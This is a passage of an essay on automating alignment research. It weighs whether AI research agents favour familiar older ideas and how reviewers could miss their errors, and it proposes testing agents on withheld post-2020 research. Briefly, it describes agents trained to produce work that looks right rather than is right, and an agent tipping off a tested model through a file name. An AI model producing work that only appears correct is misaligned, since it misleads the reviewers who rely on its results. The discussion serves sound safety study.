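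Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste, but this depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose that one in ten of an experienced researcher's ideas works, compared with one in a hundred of an agent's, and that a test passes every idea that works and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 ideas, the researcher gets 10 real successes and about 5 false ones. The agent needs 1,000 ideas to get 10 real successes and also gets about 50 false ones, so only one in six of its apparent successes is real.

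A second, independent test of everything that passed would raise the agent's figure to four in five. A second test with the same flaw as the first would remove few of the false successes. Testing many ideas can therefore compensate for poor judgment in choosing them when the tests are reliable and varied, but it helps little when every test depends on the same assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important judgments in a safety assessment have no reliable test. Developers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it causes harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the new model. Later research often corrects bad scientific judgments, but here the developer might release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

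They also expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI-written research than in people's work. Training rewards agents for work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will be the ones people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Reviewers will have far more papers to read, with more shared errors among them, and may eventually meet arguments they can't follow. If agents also prefer familiar ideas, reviewers who know the same literature are unlikely to question a framing they have seen many times.

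A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compares the danger to how banks priced bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts used a formula called the Gaussian copula, with correlations estimated from a period when house prices only rose. Each calculation was reasonable for that period, but the overall result was disastrously wrong once conditions changed. An old alignment literature could mislead agents in the same way, because comparing its papers with one another would not reveal that they all described an earlier kind of AI.

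Even research that experiments can test may depend on an idea that nobody has thought to question. Another commenter, replying to Carlsmith's essay, had found two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10. In the commenter's view, repeating the experiments would only confirm both figures, because one of them rested on a wrong assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith replied that researchers could test this explanation once somebody proposed it. The commenter answered that a person can check a missing idea that a model points out, but has nothing to check if the model reports that none is missing. An agent that favored familiar ideas could run many sound experiments without looking for the missing idea.

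Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He thinks people can probably build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without major advances of the kind that can't be tested. Those systems could then run many experiments on ways to supervise conceptual work. This plan assumes the systems would try new forms of supervision, so a strong preference for established ones would weaken it.

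### Would it be worse than what happens now?

The same preference would affect research on making AI more capable. If it slowed both kinds of research equally, alignment would not fall further behind. Carlsmith finds some comfort in this overlap, because companies have strong commercial reasons to fix problems that affect all research. But the fixes might come too late, after AI systems have begun to speed up AI development. Developers can often measure whether a new model is more capable, which would push agents away from outdated methods faster in capabilities research than in conceptual alignment research. A company can also try again if a new model disappoints, but may not be able to after releasing a dangerous one.

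Old alignment ideas may also be right. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include three proposals from 2018, one of which is debate, where AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. Researchers could begin to test such ideas as models became more capable. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still name scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate, as one of two leading approaches, although they doubt that existing versions can combine overlapping evidence properly. A model that recommended debate today would suggest an eight-year-old idea that specialists still take seriously. Alignment has no official updates, so it is often unclear whether a newer proposal has replaced an older one.

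Human researchers follow fashion too. Despite a lack of evidence, 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to illustrate how unreliable scientists' judgment can be, and they expect human reviewers of alignment research to share biases.

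The argument depends on whether models share more of their errors than people do. That seems likely for copies of one model, because human research groups differ in training, methods and interests. But alignment is a small field where many people read the same papers, so their errors may be correlated too. The TASTE researchers often disagreed at first about which proposals were better. That suggests they don't share strong biases about them, but it also means that any one researcher's opinion is weak evidence.

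People may also trust AI-written research less from the start. Another commenter on the LessWrong summary expects readers to know that such work contains mistakes, and to learn no more from millions of AI-written papers than from thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This reaction seems plausible, but it could also keep old ideas in favor, because people who discount new evidence stay closer to what they already believe. They might be hard to persuade of a better idea found by an agent.

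### Hiding recent research from a model

Researchers could test part of the argument by training a model without recent alignment research and seeing whether it reaches the later ideas. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) proposes this test for automated researchers before people rely on them, in response to the worry that a model trained on people's flawed ideas will simply repeat them. Developers would hold out data from after 2020 and see how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 the agents could discover. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, since more finished research came after those cutoffs.

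In a careful version, researchers would give the agents a description of a problem as people understood it at the cutoff, along with the literature of the time. They would also provide enough computing power to run experiments, since many of the later ideas came from experimental results. The researchers would record the agents' own proposals, then describe the withheld ideas, mix them with older ones, remove all names and dates, and ask the agents which to pursue. An agent that proposed the later ideas unaided would show that it can get beyond the older literature. Choosing from the mixed list is a better test of preference, because a model can't prefer an old idea to one it has never encountered.

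Leaks could make the agents look better than they are. A web page first published before the cutoff may include later edits, and the people who write post-training examples may know the later research. Describing a problem in today's terms can also give away the answer.

Removing too much would have the opposite effect. A model with no text from after 2020 would know nothing about ChatGPT or the systems that followed, so it would lack many of the facts that led people to the later ideas. A commenter on Clymer's post warned that strict limits on an AI's knowledge could severely limit its usefulness for many kinds of research. Removing only alignment papers would leave the model more capable, but more of the later ideas would leak through, because other machine learning papers discuss them. With an older model, researchers couldn't easily tell whether it failed because it relied on old ideas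 or because it was weak.

A proposal could also match a later idea by luck. If each had a 2% chance of doing so, 100 proposals would have an 87% chance of producing at least one match. To account for this, the researchers would need to apply the same matching rule to an equal number of human proposals from around the cutoff date. Those proposals would also be the best available human baseline, because today's researchers can't forget what they have learned since then.

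Scoring agents against the research of 2020 to 2025 would also introduce errors. An agent would lose marks for missing a fashionable but useless idea and get no credit for finding something better than the published work. The test should therefore count only later ideas that other groups have found to work, and researchers should try the agents' most promising alternatives.

Even a clear failure would not show that the agents missed the later ideas because older ones were more common in their training text. To test that, researchers could train a second model on the same documents, but with fewer copies of the ones that describe the older approaches. If the second model proposed or chose the newer ideas more often, the frequency of the older ones would be at least part of the cause.
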